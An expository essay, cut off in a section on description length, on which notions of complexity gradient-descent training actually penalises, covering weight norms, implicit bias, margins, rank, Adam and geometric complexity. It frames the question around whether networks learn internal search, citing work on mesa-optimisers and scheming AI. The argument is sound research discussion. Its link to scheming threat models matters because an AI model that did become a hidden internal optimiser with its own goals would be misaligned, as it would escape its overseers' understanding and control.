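# Which notion of complexity neural network training actually penalises

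## What it means for training to penalise complexity

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training uses examples to set these parameters, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network's outputs miss the right answers on the training data. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the parameters a small distance the other way, with η setting the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in everyday use, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

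Networks in practical use are often overparameterised, meaning that they have far more parameters than training examples. A model with fewer parameters than constraints from the data normally has a single best setting, and the only question is whether training reaches it. When the parameters outnumber the constraints, typically infinitely many settings fit the training data perfectly, so it also matters which of these minima the algorithm reaches (*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2025). Most perfect fits do badly on new data (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*), but gradient descent tends to find ones that do well.

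The usual explanation for what networks learn is that training prefers simple solutions. People also use this premise to predict whether advanced networks will learn to plan or search internally. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls such talk "often problematically vague" about which notion of simplicity is meant and in what sense SGD selects for it.

### Parameters, function and algorithm

A complexity measure assigns a number to a network. The number can describe the network's parameters, the function it computes (which output it gives for each input), or its algorithm (the steps it takes to get from input to output).

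A very small case keeps these apart. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it, if each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Three settings of the weights all do the job:

| Network | Hidden unit h₁ | Hidden unit h₂ | Output | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
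| Counting | max(0, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ | about 3.2 |
| Difference | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | h₁ + h₂ | about 2.4 |
| Difference, rescaled | max(0, 10a − 10b) | max(0, 10b − 10a) | 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂ | about 20 |

The counting network adds the inputs and cancels the sum when both are 1. The difference network subtracts one input from the other and takes the absolute value. These are different algorithms for the same function. The rescaled network runs the difference algorithm with weights ten times larger into the hidden units and ten times smaller out of them. Any measure of the function has the same value for all three networks, and so does parameter count, since they share an architecture. The weight norm (the overall size of the parameters) is different for each network, even the two that run the same algorithm. Calling the functions the same also requires specifying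 the set of inputs, because at a = b = ½ the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

In general, a network's weights can change without changing its outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every perfect fit of a network with two linear layers. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse leaves the output the same, but can change the hidden activity almost arbitrarily. In one of the paper's solutions, the hidden activity for a set of items forms the shape of an elephant. Among the solutions with the smallest weight norm, however, the training data alone determine which inputs have similar hidden activity. So a preference about parameters can determine something about a network's internals that its function leaves open. This is one way a preference for small weights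 might affect internal search.

Establishing whether trained networks use different algorithms is harder than the XOR table suggests. The best-known case is addition modulo 59, where sums wrap round as hours do on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on this task and described two algorithms. Both place each number at an angle on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the points' coordinates together. The Pizza averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, which can be done with absolute values instead of multiplication. Under the Pizza, the score for the right answer should shrink as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint approaches the centre. Zhong and colleagues found this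 pattern in a transformer with constant attention but not in a standard one.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two published models. In each, the first-layer activity they analysed lay on the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that both architectures implement one algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a shared abstract algorithm, but acknowledges low-level differences. Part of the disagreement is about which level of description to use, which more measurements will not settle.

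A plain count is less open to dispute. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. (A different number of units is a weaker thing than a different algorithm.)

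Conversely, one network can have many descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each of which could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. Measuring the complexity of "the algorithm" therefore requires a rule for picking one interpretation, and they found that preferring the sparsest did not single one out.

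### Three senses of "penalise"

Training penalises a complexity measure if it favours lower values of that measure among solutions of equal loss. The most direct way to do this is to add a term to the loss. Weight decay, for example, trains on L(θ) + β‖θ‖², where L(θ) is the original loss, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each step then shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction, in addition to the update from L(θ). This penalty is explicit in the training code, but such penalties cannot fully explain why networks generalise because, as Vardi points out, networks seem to generalise well without them.

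Implicit bias is a training procedure's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, when no term in the loss imposes that preference. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the line through those two points. It stops at (1, 2), the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm. From (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4), the perfect fit nearest to that start. Vardi reviews the general result for linear regression, which is that training finds the fit closest to where it began.

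The preference also depends on how the weights enter the model. In a diagonal linear network, each of w₁ and w₂ is replaced by a product of several weights, one per layer. Gradient descent from small initial weights then approaches a nearly sparse solution, close to (0, 2.5) in the example. Earlier work proved this for an idealised, continuous version of training. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the result to ordinary and stochastic gradient descent for any number of layers, and quantifies how the step size changes the preference. Few exact results exist for nonlinear networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete characterisation for models with one or two neurons, on sufficiently high-dimensional data.

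Some papers, such as *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, use "implicit bias" to mean a tendency to find solutions that generalise well. The narrower definition leaves open whether the preferred solutions generalise well.

A preference can also arise regardless of the path gradient descent takes, because some functions occupy more of parameter space than others. Suppose a network has two weights, each −1, 0 or 1, and outputs their product times x. Five of the nine possible settings give the zero function, two give x and two give −x. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) states the volume hypothesis as the claim that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions in parameter space are the main factor determining what gradient descent produces.

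One can test this by replacing gradient descent with guess and check, which means drawing random weights until a setting fits the data, then measuring how well it does on new data. Early results conflicted, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) traces the conflict to the amount of data. The guess-and-check experiments in which random draws did worse than SGD had used at most 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues took networks of roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and estimated how many settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy on 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient descent over random draws generally shrank as the data grew. Architecture also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified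 stand-in for a network, guess and check generalises worse with greater width and better with greater depth. Path and volume therefore both seem to matter, to degrees that vary from case to case, though these experiments used networks far smaller than a modern language model.

If "simple" only means "common among random parameters", then the claim that volume favours simple functions is true by definition. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity". The claim can be false only if we measure simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on volume.

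### Why a penalised measure can still rise

In the regression example, the weight norm climbs steadily from 0 to about 2.2, which is lower than in any other perfect fit. A network that starts with small weights usually has to enlarge them to fit the data, so a measure can rise throughout training even when training penalises it. This is also true with weight decay, because the norm still grows wherever growth reduces the data loss by more than it increases the penalty.

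Classification gives a more extreme case. The usual logistic loss approaches zero as the outputs grow more confident but never reaches it. Once a linear classifier separates the two classes, doubling its weights always lowers the loss, and the norm grows without limit during training. Vardi reports a result of Soudry and colleagues that the direction of the weights still converges, to that of the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. A rise in some measure over training is therefore poor evidence that training does not penalise it, and comparing solutions at the same loss is more informative.

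### Internal search, and two tests

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Internal search in a trained network is therefore computation that generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects among them. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent, which searches over parameters, the base optimiser. If the network it produces is also an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is used as the opposite of *meta*).

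This definition of an optimiser depends only on internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search; a human designer did the searching. Similarly, suppose two networks play perfect noughts and crosses. One is a lookup solution, with a stored reply for every position, and the other searches through possible continuations. Only the second is an optimiser, even if both make the same moves in every game.

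Whether a network searches internally is thus a property of its algorithm. A measure defined only on functions gives the same value to a searching network and to a lookup network that computes the same function. Such a measure can bear on search only indirectly, if searching networks tend to compute different functions from other networks. Observing outputs has the same limit. In work by He and colleagues, a small noisy recurrent network and a feed-forward chain have outputs that, at a chosen delay, depend on the input in exactly the same way, so no number of trials observing only those outputs can distinguish the two. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

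Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, from the winter 2022 cohort of an alignment research programme, argues against expecting a distinct search module. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and to repeat a search step it would need a copy of that step in layer after layer, which wastes space. The essay instead predicts a messy stack of heuristics with pieces of search mixed in, similar to how a chess grandmaster plays with one second to move. The argument concerns a single pass through the network, and a model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps. If the argument is right, search comes in degrees, and a measure could at best track how much of it a network does.

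Two tests apply to every measure. The first is whether gradient descent favours lower values of it at equal loss, be it through a term added to the loss, the path of descent or the volume of parameter space. The second is whether the measure separates networks that search from networks that do not, ideally among networks with the same behaviour. It also matters which of the two kinds scores lower. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length (the number of bits needed to specify a solution) to favour mesa-optimisers, and a penalty on computing time to disfavour them.

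An argument that training favours search because search is simple has to use the same measure of complexity throughout. Showing that gradient descent keeps weights small and that search has a short description is not enough, because the argument also needs a link between small weights and short descriptions.

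## Parameter count and the size of the weights

The easiest complexity measures to compute are the parameter count d and the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Statisticians relied on the parameter count long before anyone trained large networks, and many theorems about implicit bias concern the weight norm.

### Why classical theory counted parameters

A model with many parameters can fit many different datasets, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that it has found a real pattern. Bayesian model selection puts a number on this. It scores a model by the probability that the model gives to the observed data, averaged over all parameter settings in proportion to their prior probability. Suppose there are n examples, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around a single best setting θ̂. Then only settings within roughly 1/√n of θ̂,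 in each of the d directions, still explain the data well. They fill a fraction of about (1/√n)^d, or n^(−d/2), of the prior. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log P(data) ≈ n L(θ̂) + (d/2) log n,

where L(θ̂) is the average loss per example, measured as a negative log probability. The second term is the charge for parameters. With 10,000 examples, one more parameter costs about 4.6, so it pays for itself only if it makes the data at least 100 times as probable.

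The penalty becomes absurdly large for a neural network. An image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images would have a penalty of about 8.9 million. Guessing every label at random from ten classes gives a total loss of about 115,000, so the formula would favour guessing over any network of that size, however well the network predicted. The derivation does not cover this case, because the loss of such a network has flat directions, like the rescaling in the XOR example. For these singular models, a smaller number, the local learning coefficient, replaces d/2. Parameter count might still matter in some other way, but experiments would have to test that.

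### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained that classifier, a small version of an architecture called Inception, on the CIFAR10 image dataset. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained it again with the same settings. There was nothing left to learn, but the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, about the rate of random guessing. Other architectures behaved in the same way:

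| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

All these figures come from training without weight decay or added image variations. The largest network in the table is 33 percentage points less accurate than Inception, which has slightly fewer parameters. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

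Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide, then places one hidden unit's threshold just before each point. Each successive point along the line switches on one more unit, whose output weight can be set to produce the required value without changing the output at earlier points. This is a lookup solution, with one hidden unit for each stored answer. Networks of ordinary size therefore have more than enough parameters for lookup, and parameter count cannot explain why they learn anything else.

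Weight decay does not explain generalisation either. Switching it off in the CIFAR10 experiments lowered test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. With weight decay on, Inception and the plain networks still fitted random labels perfectly, although AlexNet failed to converge.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random-label results to argue against the claim that gradient descent reaches such a small part of what a network can represent that the effective class of models is simple. If that class were simple, accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data should stay close together. Random labels force low accuracy on new data, so training accuracy should also have been low, but it was nearly perfect. The results are still consistent with the weaker claim that training can reach complicated solutions but favours simpler ones when the data allow them.

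### Double descent and the effective number of parameters

Classical statistics predicts that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the parameter count rises. The error first falls, because the model can represent more of the pattern, and later rises, because the model also fits noise. In 2019 Belkin and co-authors drew attention to a second fall, which begins once there are more parameters than training examples. This pattern, called double descent, appears in neural networks, decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

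In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object to the use of parameter count as the horizontal axis in Belkin's plots. They repeated the experiments that did not use neural networks and found that the second fall in test error begins exactly where the method of adding parameters changes. A decision tree gains parameters by gaining leaves, but it cannot have more leaves than training examples, so the original experiment then added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. Varying only the number of leaves, or only the number of trees, gives an ordinary curve with no second fall. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

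The switch is less visible in linear regression. With up to n features, least squares has one solution. Beyond n, the experiment uses the perfect fit with the smallest weight norm. Curth and colleagues show that this fit makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on just n features, extracted from the inputs without using the labels. Past the threshold, the labels therefore still determine only n coefficients. Adding more raw features just improves the n extracted features.

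They then count parameters by their effect on predictions. All the methods they study predict with a weighted sum of training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. To get the effective number of parameters, they average the sum of the squared weights over some set of inputs and multiply by n. Averaging the labels of the k nearest examples gives k weights of 1/k, so the effective number is n/k. For ordinary regression with fewer features than examples, it equals the number of features, which matches the usual parameter count. For a regression that fits perfectly, the effective number on the training inputs is always n, because the prediction for each input is its own label. On new inputs it falls as raw parameters increase past the threshold, and the test error plotted against it is U-shaped again.

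Curth and colleagues leave the question open for deep networks. Other researchers have used the curvature of the loss to count effective parameters in neural networks, but Curth and colleagues point out that in linear regression this count does not decrease after the interpolation threshold, so it cannot explain double descent there.

The architecture fixes d, so gradient descent cannot change it, but gradient descent can affect the effective number, as the earlier regression example shows. The single training input was (1, 2), with target 5. The perfect fit with weights (1, 2) predicts by multiplying that target by 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, the fit (0, 2.5) by 0.5x₂, and the fit (5, 0) by x₁. All three multipliers equal 1 on the training input. On new inputs whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared multipliers are 0.2, 0.25 and 1. Gradient descent from zero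 reaches (1, 2), which has the lowest average of any perfect fit. This ranking depends on the distribution of new inputs, since the fit (0, 2.5) would have an effective number of zero if x₂ were always 0.

The example also shows that a model with more parameters can have smaller weights. With only x₁, the one perfect fit is w₁ = 5, which has norm 5. Adding x₂ lowers the smallest norm of any perfect fit to about 2.2. An extra feature can never raise this minimum, because its weight can be zero. Ranking the two models' complexity by weight norm therefore gives the opposite order from ranking it by parameter count.

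### The smallest perfect fit in linear regression

If gradient descent on a linear model starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, that fit has the smallest norm of any perfect fit. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, and let y hold their targets. Each step of SGD adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always a combination of training inputs, w = Xᵀα. A perfect fit means Xw = y, so XXᵀα = y, which has exactly one solution when no training input is a combination of the others. Any other perfect fit has the form w + v with Xv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every training input and hence to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

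The flatness of the minimum plays no part in this, since the loss has the same curvature at every perfect fit.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the norm also predicts performance. They applied the minimum-norm method to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2% with a norm of about 220. When they first preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to about 390. A smaller norm therefore does not generally mean better predictions. However, the two norms were measured on different features, and the theorem applies only to comparisons between fits that use the same features, so the experiment does not contradict the result that gradient descent penalises the norm.

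### Classification and the margin

In classification the norm grows forever, as the earlier discussion of logistic loss explained, so the results concern the direction of the weights. Write the two classes as y = 1 and y = −1. The margin of an example is y times the model's output, and it is positive when the classification is correct. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for a linear classifier on separable data

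w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps, ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows much more slowly than log t. In regression the final fit depends on the starting point, but here every starting point leads to the same direction.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail, so an example with margin 20 contributes only about 1/22,000 as much to the gradient as one with margin 10. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate every update. The weights end up as a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that identifies ŵ.

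The direction of the weights converges very slowly. After t training steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the final one has usually fallen only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. A real training run may stop long before it reaches the limit the theorem describes.

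For deep networks the theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network (one whose hidden units replace negative totals with zero, as in the XOR example) is homogeneous if it has no biases, and L is its number of layers. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The norm ‖θ‖ grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/L).

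Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that the direction of the weights settles, because the path it traces has finite length. Lyu and Li had left open the possibility that it keeps circling. Ji and Telgarsky's proof excludes networks with biases or skip connections (links that carry a layer's input around it), including transformers. However, they observed the margins settling in DenseNet, an image network that has both.

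The limiting direction satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖² while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A point that meets these conditions is stationary, but it need not have the smallest norm. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that the limit is the global minimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth, but may not even be a local minimum in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For some datasets, random initialisation of these ReLU networks leads with positive probability to a point that is not a local minimum.

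In their construction, one hidden unit grows without limit while another never moves. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units is trained on two positive examples, at (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and that one unit starts active on both examples and the other on neither. The inactive unit has zero gradient, so it stays where it is. The active unit has to fit both examples, so it turns towards (0, 1), a direction in which each example extends only ¼. Reaching a margin of 1 this way takes a squared weight norm of 8. Two units, each pointing at one example, would need only about 3.9, but training never reaches that solution because the inactive unit doesn't move.

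Vardi and colleagues show that training tends towards a local minimum of the norm problem for networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, if every hidden unit has a nonzero input on every training example. That minimum may not be the global one. For nonlinear networks in general, the theorems show only that training tends towards a stationary point of the norm problem, which is much weaker than finding the smallest weights.

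### What small weights mean for the function

Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weight norm but not the function, so a fair comparison of algorithms should use the scaling that gives each one its smallest norm. For a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, rescaling leaves the product ‖w‖|a| unchanged, so the sum ‖w‖² + a² is smallest when ‖w‖ = |a|, where it equals 2‖w‖|a|.

In the XOR example, this reduces the norm of the rescaled difference network from about 20 to 2.4, the same as for the other difference network. The norm of the counting network falls only to about 3.1. Even at the best scaling, the weight norm in this example is lower for subtracting than for counting. The mathematics so far does not show whether search would have a higher or lower norm than lookup.

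Training does not always find the best scaling. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps ‖w‖² − a² constant for each unit, so it does not remove an initial imbalance between ‖w‖ and |a|. In classification, the imbalance becomes negligible as the weights grow. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves that ‖w‖ = |a| for every unit in the limiting directions of one-hidden-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative totals instead of setting them to zero. Weight decay also removes the imbalance, whatever the loss.

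With the scaling settled, a norm on weights becomes a norm on functions. If a linear network computes W = W₂W₁, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) for a given W is the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values (the amounts by which W stretches space along perpendicular directions). If W has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the factors W₂ = UΣ^½ and W₁ = Σ^½Vᵀ achieve this minimum. No other factors do better, because the nuclear norm is the trace of UᵀW₂W₁V, which is at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, and this product is at most ½(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²).

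For a ReLU network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, the corresponding quantity is total curvature, a result due to Savarese and co-authors. Each hidden unit puts one kink in the graph, at which the slope changes by ‖w‖|a|. Adding up the changes of slope gives the total curvature, and half the squared weight norm, leaving out biases, cannot be less than this. A wide enough network can match it, except where the slopes at the far ends need more. (A straight line has no curvature, but a ReLU network still needs two units to draw it.)

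This makes it possible to calculate the weight norm that memorisation requires. Suppose there are 101 points spaced 0.01 apart from 0 to 1. If the labels are 0 up to some point in the middle and 1 afterwards, the graph that joins them has slopes 0, 100 and 0, so its total curvature is 200. If the labels alternate between 0 and 1, the slope flips between 100 and −100 at each of the 99 interior points, so the total curvature is 19,800. No function through the same points can have less total curvature, because somewhere between each pair of neighbours its slope must equal that of the line joining them. The same network can have enough parameters to fit both sets of labels, but fitting the alternating labels takes about 100 times the squared weight norm. A preference for small weights can therefore favour regular functions over memorised noise, and still permit memorisation when the labels can't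 be fitted without it.

Vardi and colleagues collect similar results for linear classifiers of the form β·x, from work by Gunasekar and co-authors. The same norm on the weights has a different meaning for each architecture:

| Architecture | What the smallest weights minimise |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network | Euclidean norm of β |
| Diagonal linear network with L layers | Sum of \|βᵢ\|^(2/L), which favours sparse β |
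| Convolutional linear network with L layers and full-width filters | The same sum over the frequencies in β |
| Product of two matrices | Nuclear norm |
| ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer | Total curvature, with a correction for the end slopes |

A diagonal network and a fully connected network can express exactly the same linear classifiers, but a preference for small weights favours different classifiers in each. We therefore can't infer which functions or algorithms training prefers from its preference for small weights alone.

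### A matrix problem in which every norm grows

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a very small example to prove that no single norm describes what gradient descent minimises in every case when it trains a product of matrices. Arora and co-authors had conjectured this, whereas Gunasekar and co-authors had conjectured that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm when the steps and initial weights are small.

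The task is to complete a two-by-two matrix W whose top left entry, z, is missing. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, and the bottom right entry is 0. The model is a product of two or more matrices, and training minimises the squared error on the three known entries.

1. *A small norm needs a moderate z.* Every value of z fits the data perfectly. The nuclear norm and other common matrix norms are smallest at z = 0, and for any norm whatever, the fits that come close to the minimum have z in a bounded interval.
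2. *A low rank needs a large z.* The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. Every perfect fit has rank 2, but as z grows one singular value shrinks towards zero. At z = 0 both singular values are 1, and at z = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1. The matrix gets as close to rank 1 as one likes without reaching it.
3. *The determinant keeps its sign.* The determinant here is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started from matrices balanced in size, can never change its sign. Every perfect fit has determinant −1, but under common random initialisations the determinant starts positive half the time.
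4. *From a positive start, z must grow without bound.* As the loss falls, the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0. The determinant stays positive only if z times the bottom right entry exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries, which is close to 1. So z has to exceed roughly 1 divided by a number that is going to zero.

As the loss goes to zero, every norm of W therefore goes to infinity, at least as fast as 1/√loss, while W gets arbitrarily close to a matrix of rank 1. The weights grow too, because half the squared norm of two factors is at least the nuclear norm of their product. Setting z = 0 would give a perfect fit with a squared weight norm of only 4, but training moves ever further away from that solution.

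Razin and Cohen chose this problem because minimising the norm conflicts with minimising the rank. Their theorem covers only starting points with a positive determinant. They prove that the loss reaches zero for two factors started from a scaled identity matrix, and rely on experiments for the other cases. If the bottom right entry is a small number ε instead of 0, the norm no longer diverges, but it still ends far above the minimum. In experiments with ordinary small steps, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, and this effect was clearer with three or more factors than with two.

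They suggest that gradient descent in these models lowers rank, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats this interpretation. In further experiments they factorised tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which corresponds to training a certain kind of nonlinear network. Training again tended towards low rank, using a definition of rank suited to tensors.

Rank also bears on how many parameters a network effectively uses. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but specifying one of rank 2 takes only 396 free numbers. Where gradient descent favours low rank, it therefore favours solutions that could be written with far fewer parameters than the architecture has. These results are for matrix and tensor factorisation, which are much simpler than the networks people use. When combined with nonlinear units, low-rank maps do not necessarily give a simple algorithm.

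### Adam and a different norm

Engineers generally train large language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. Soudry and colleagues note that this changes the implicit bias.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, by Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, solves a case of linear regression exactly. Let s be the vector of signs of the entries of Xᵀy. If some multiple of s fits the data perfectly, then Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp converge to that multiple when they start from zero. In the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, both signs are positive, so Adam ends at (5/3, 5/3), while gradient descent ends at (1, 2). Adam's solution has a slightly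 larger Euclidean norm, about 2.36 against 2.24, but its largest weight is smaller, about 1.67 against 2. In general, when a multiple of s fits perfectly, no other perfect fit has a smaller maximum absolute weight.

AdamW adds weight decay as a separate step, w ← w − η(u + λw), where u is Adam's normalised update and λ sets the strength of the decay. The entries of u usually lie between about −1 and 1. If they stay in that range, decay outweighs the update for any weight whose magnitude exceeds 1/λ, so no weight can settle above that size. This limit applies to each weight separately, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights.

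The difference can affect what a model learns. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem in which one feature equals the label, two features are constant and the rest each occur in only one training example. Gradient descent learns to classify new data perfectly. AdaGrad gives equal weight to the informative feature and the two constant ones, so it puts every new example in the same class. They built the problem to be extreme, but they also found that the adaptive methods generalised worse than SGD on four practical tasks in image recognition, language modelling and parsing. These were 2017 models, so the results do not show that Adam generalises worse in today's language models. But because the minimum-norm and maximum-margin theorems assume plain gradient descent, the results make it unsafe to apply them to a model trained with Adam.

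### Geometric complexity

If the meaning of the weight norm depends on the scaling, the architecture and the optimiser, we can measure the function directly instead. In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues propose geometric complexity, which is the average of ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² over the training inputs. f(x) is the network's output before any final conversion to probabilities, and ∇ₓf(x) contains its slopes with respect to the input. A function that is flat around the data scores close to zero, and one that changes sharply there scores high. For a linear model f(x) = Ax + b, geometric complexity is ‖A‖². For a ReLU network, it is the average of ‖A‖² over the linear pieces on which the data fall. Rescaling a hidden unit leaves geometric complexity unchanged.

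Dherin and colleagues argue that gradient descent lowers geometric complexity indirectly, because its steps have a finite length η. With finite steps, gradient descent follows the slope of a modified loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², more closely than the slope of L. The extra term favours regions where the loss changes little with the parameters, and under some conditions the network's outputs also change little with the parameters there. An inequality relates this sensitivity to the parameters to sensitivity to the input, which geometric complexity measures. Changes to the first layer's weights and changes to the input affect the network through the same weighted sums, so an output that is insensitive to the weights tends to be insensitive to the input. The inequality contains factors that depend on the weights and can shrink during training, so the pressure on geometric complexity is not guaranteed.

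Their experiments fit this account. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR10 with different learning rates and batch sizes, and all the networks reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both strengthen the extra term, gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Weight decay also lowered geometric complexity. As they widened the network, geometric complexity rose and then fell with the test loss, and plotting test loss against geometric complexity gave a rough U shape. This resembles what Curth and colleagues found with effective parameters, but in a deep network. Repeating most of the experiments with Adam led to very similar conclusions, so geometric complexity may depend less on the optimiser than the weight norm does.

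These networks had equal training loss, but changing the learning rate changes many properties of a network at once. The experiments therefore cannot show that training selects for low geometric complexity rather than for something that accompanies it. The evidence also comes from two small image datasets.

Like any measure of the function a network computes, geometric complexity can distinguish search from lookup only where their outputs differ. Two networks that play the same moves at noughts and crosses could still differ in geometric complexity, because it depends on the function's slopes between legal positions, where the moves do not constrain it. But nothing in the definition connects those slopes to whether a network searches.

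## Description length

The description length of a solution depends on the code used to describe it. Researchers use at least three codes for neural networks, one each for the function, the weights and the training labels.

### Three codes

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching to another programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) attributes this to the generality of programs and points out that a more restricted code makes description length computable.

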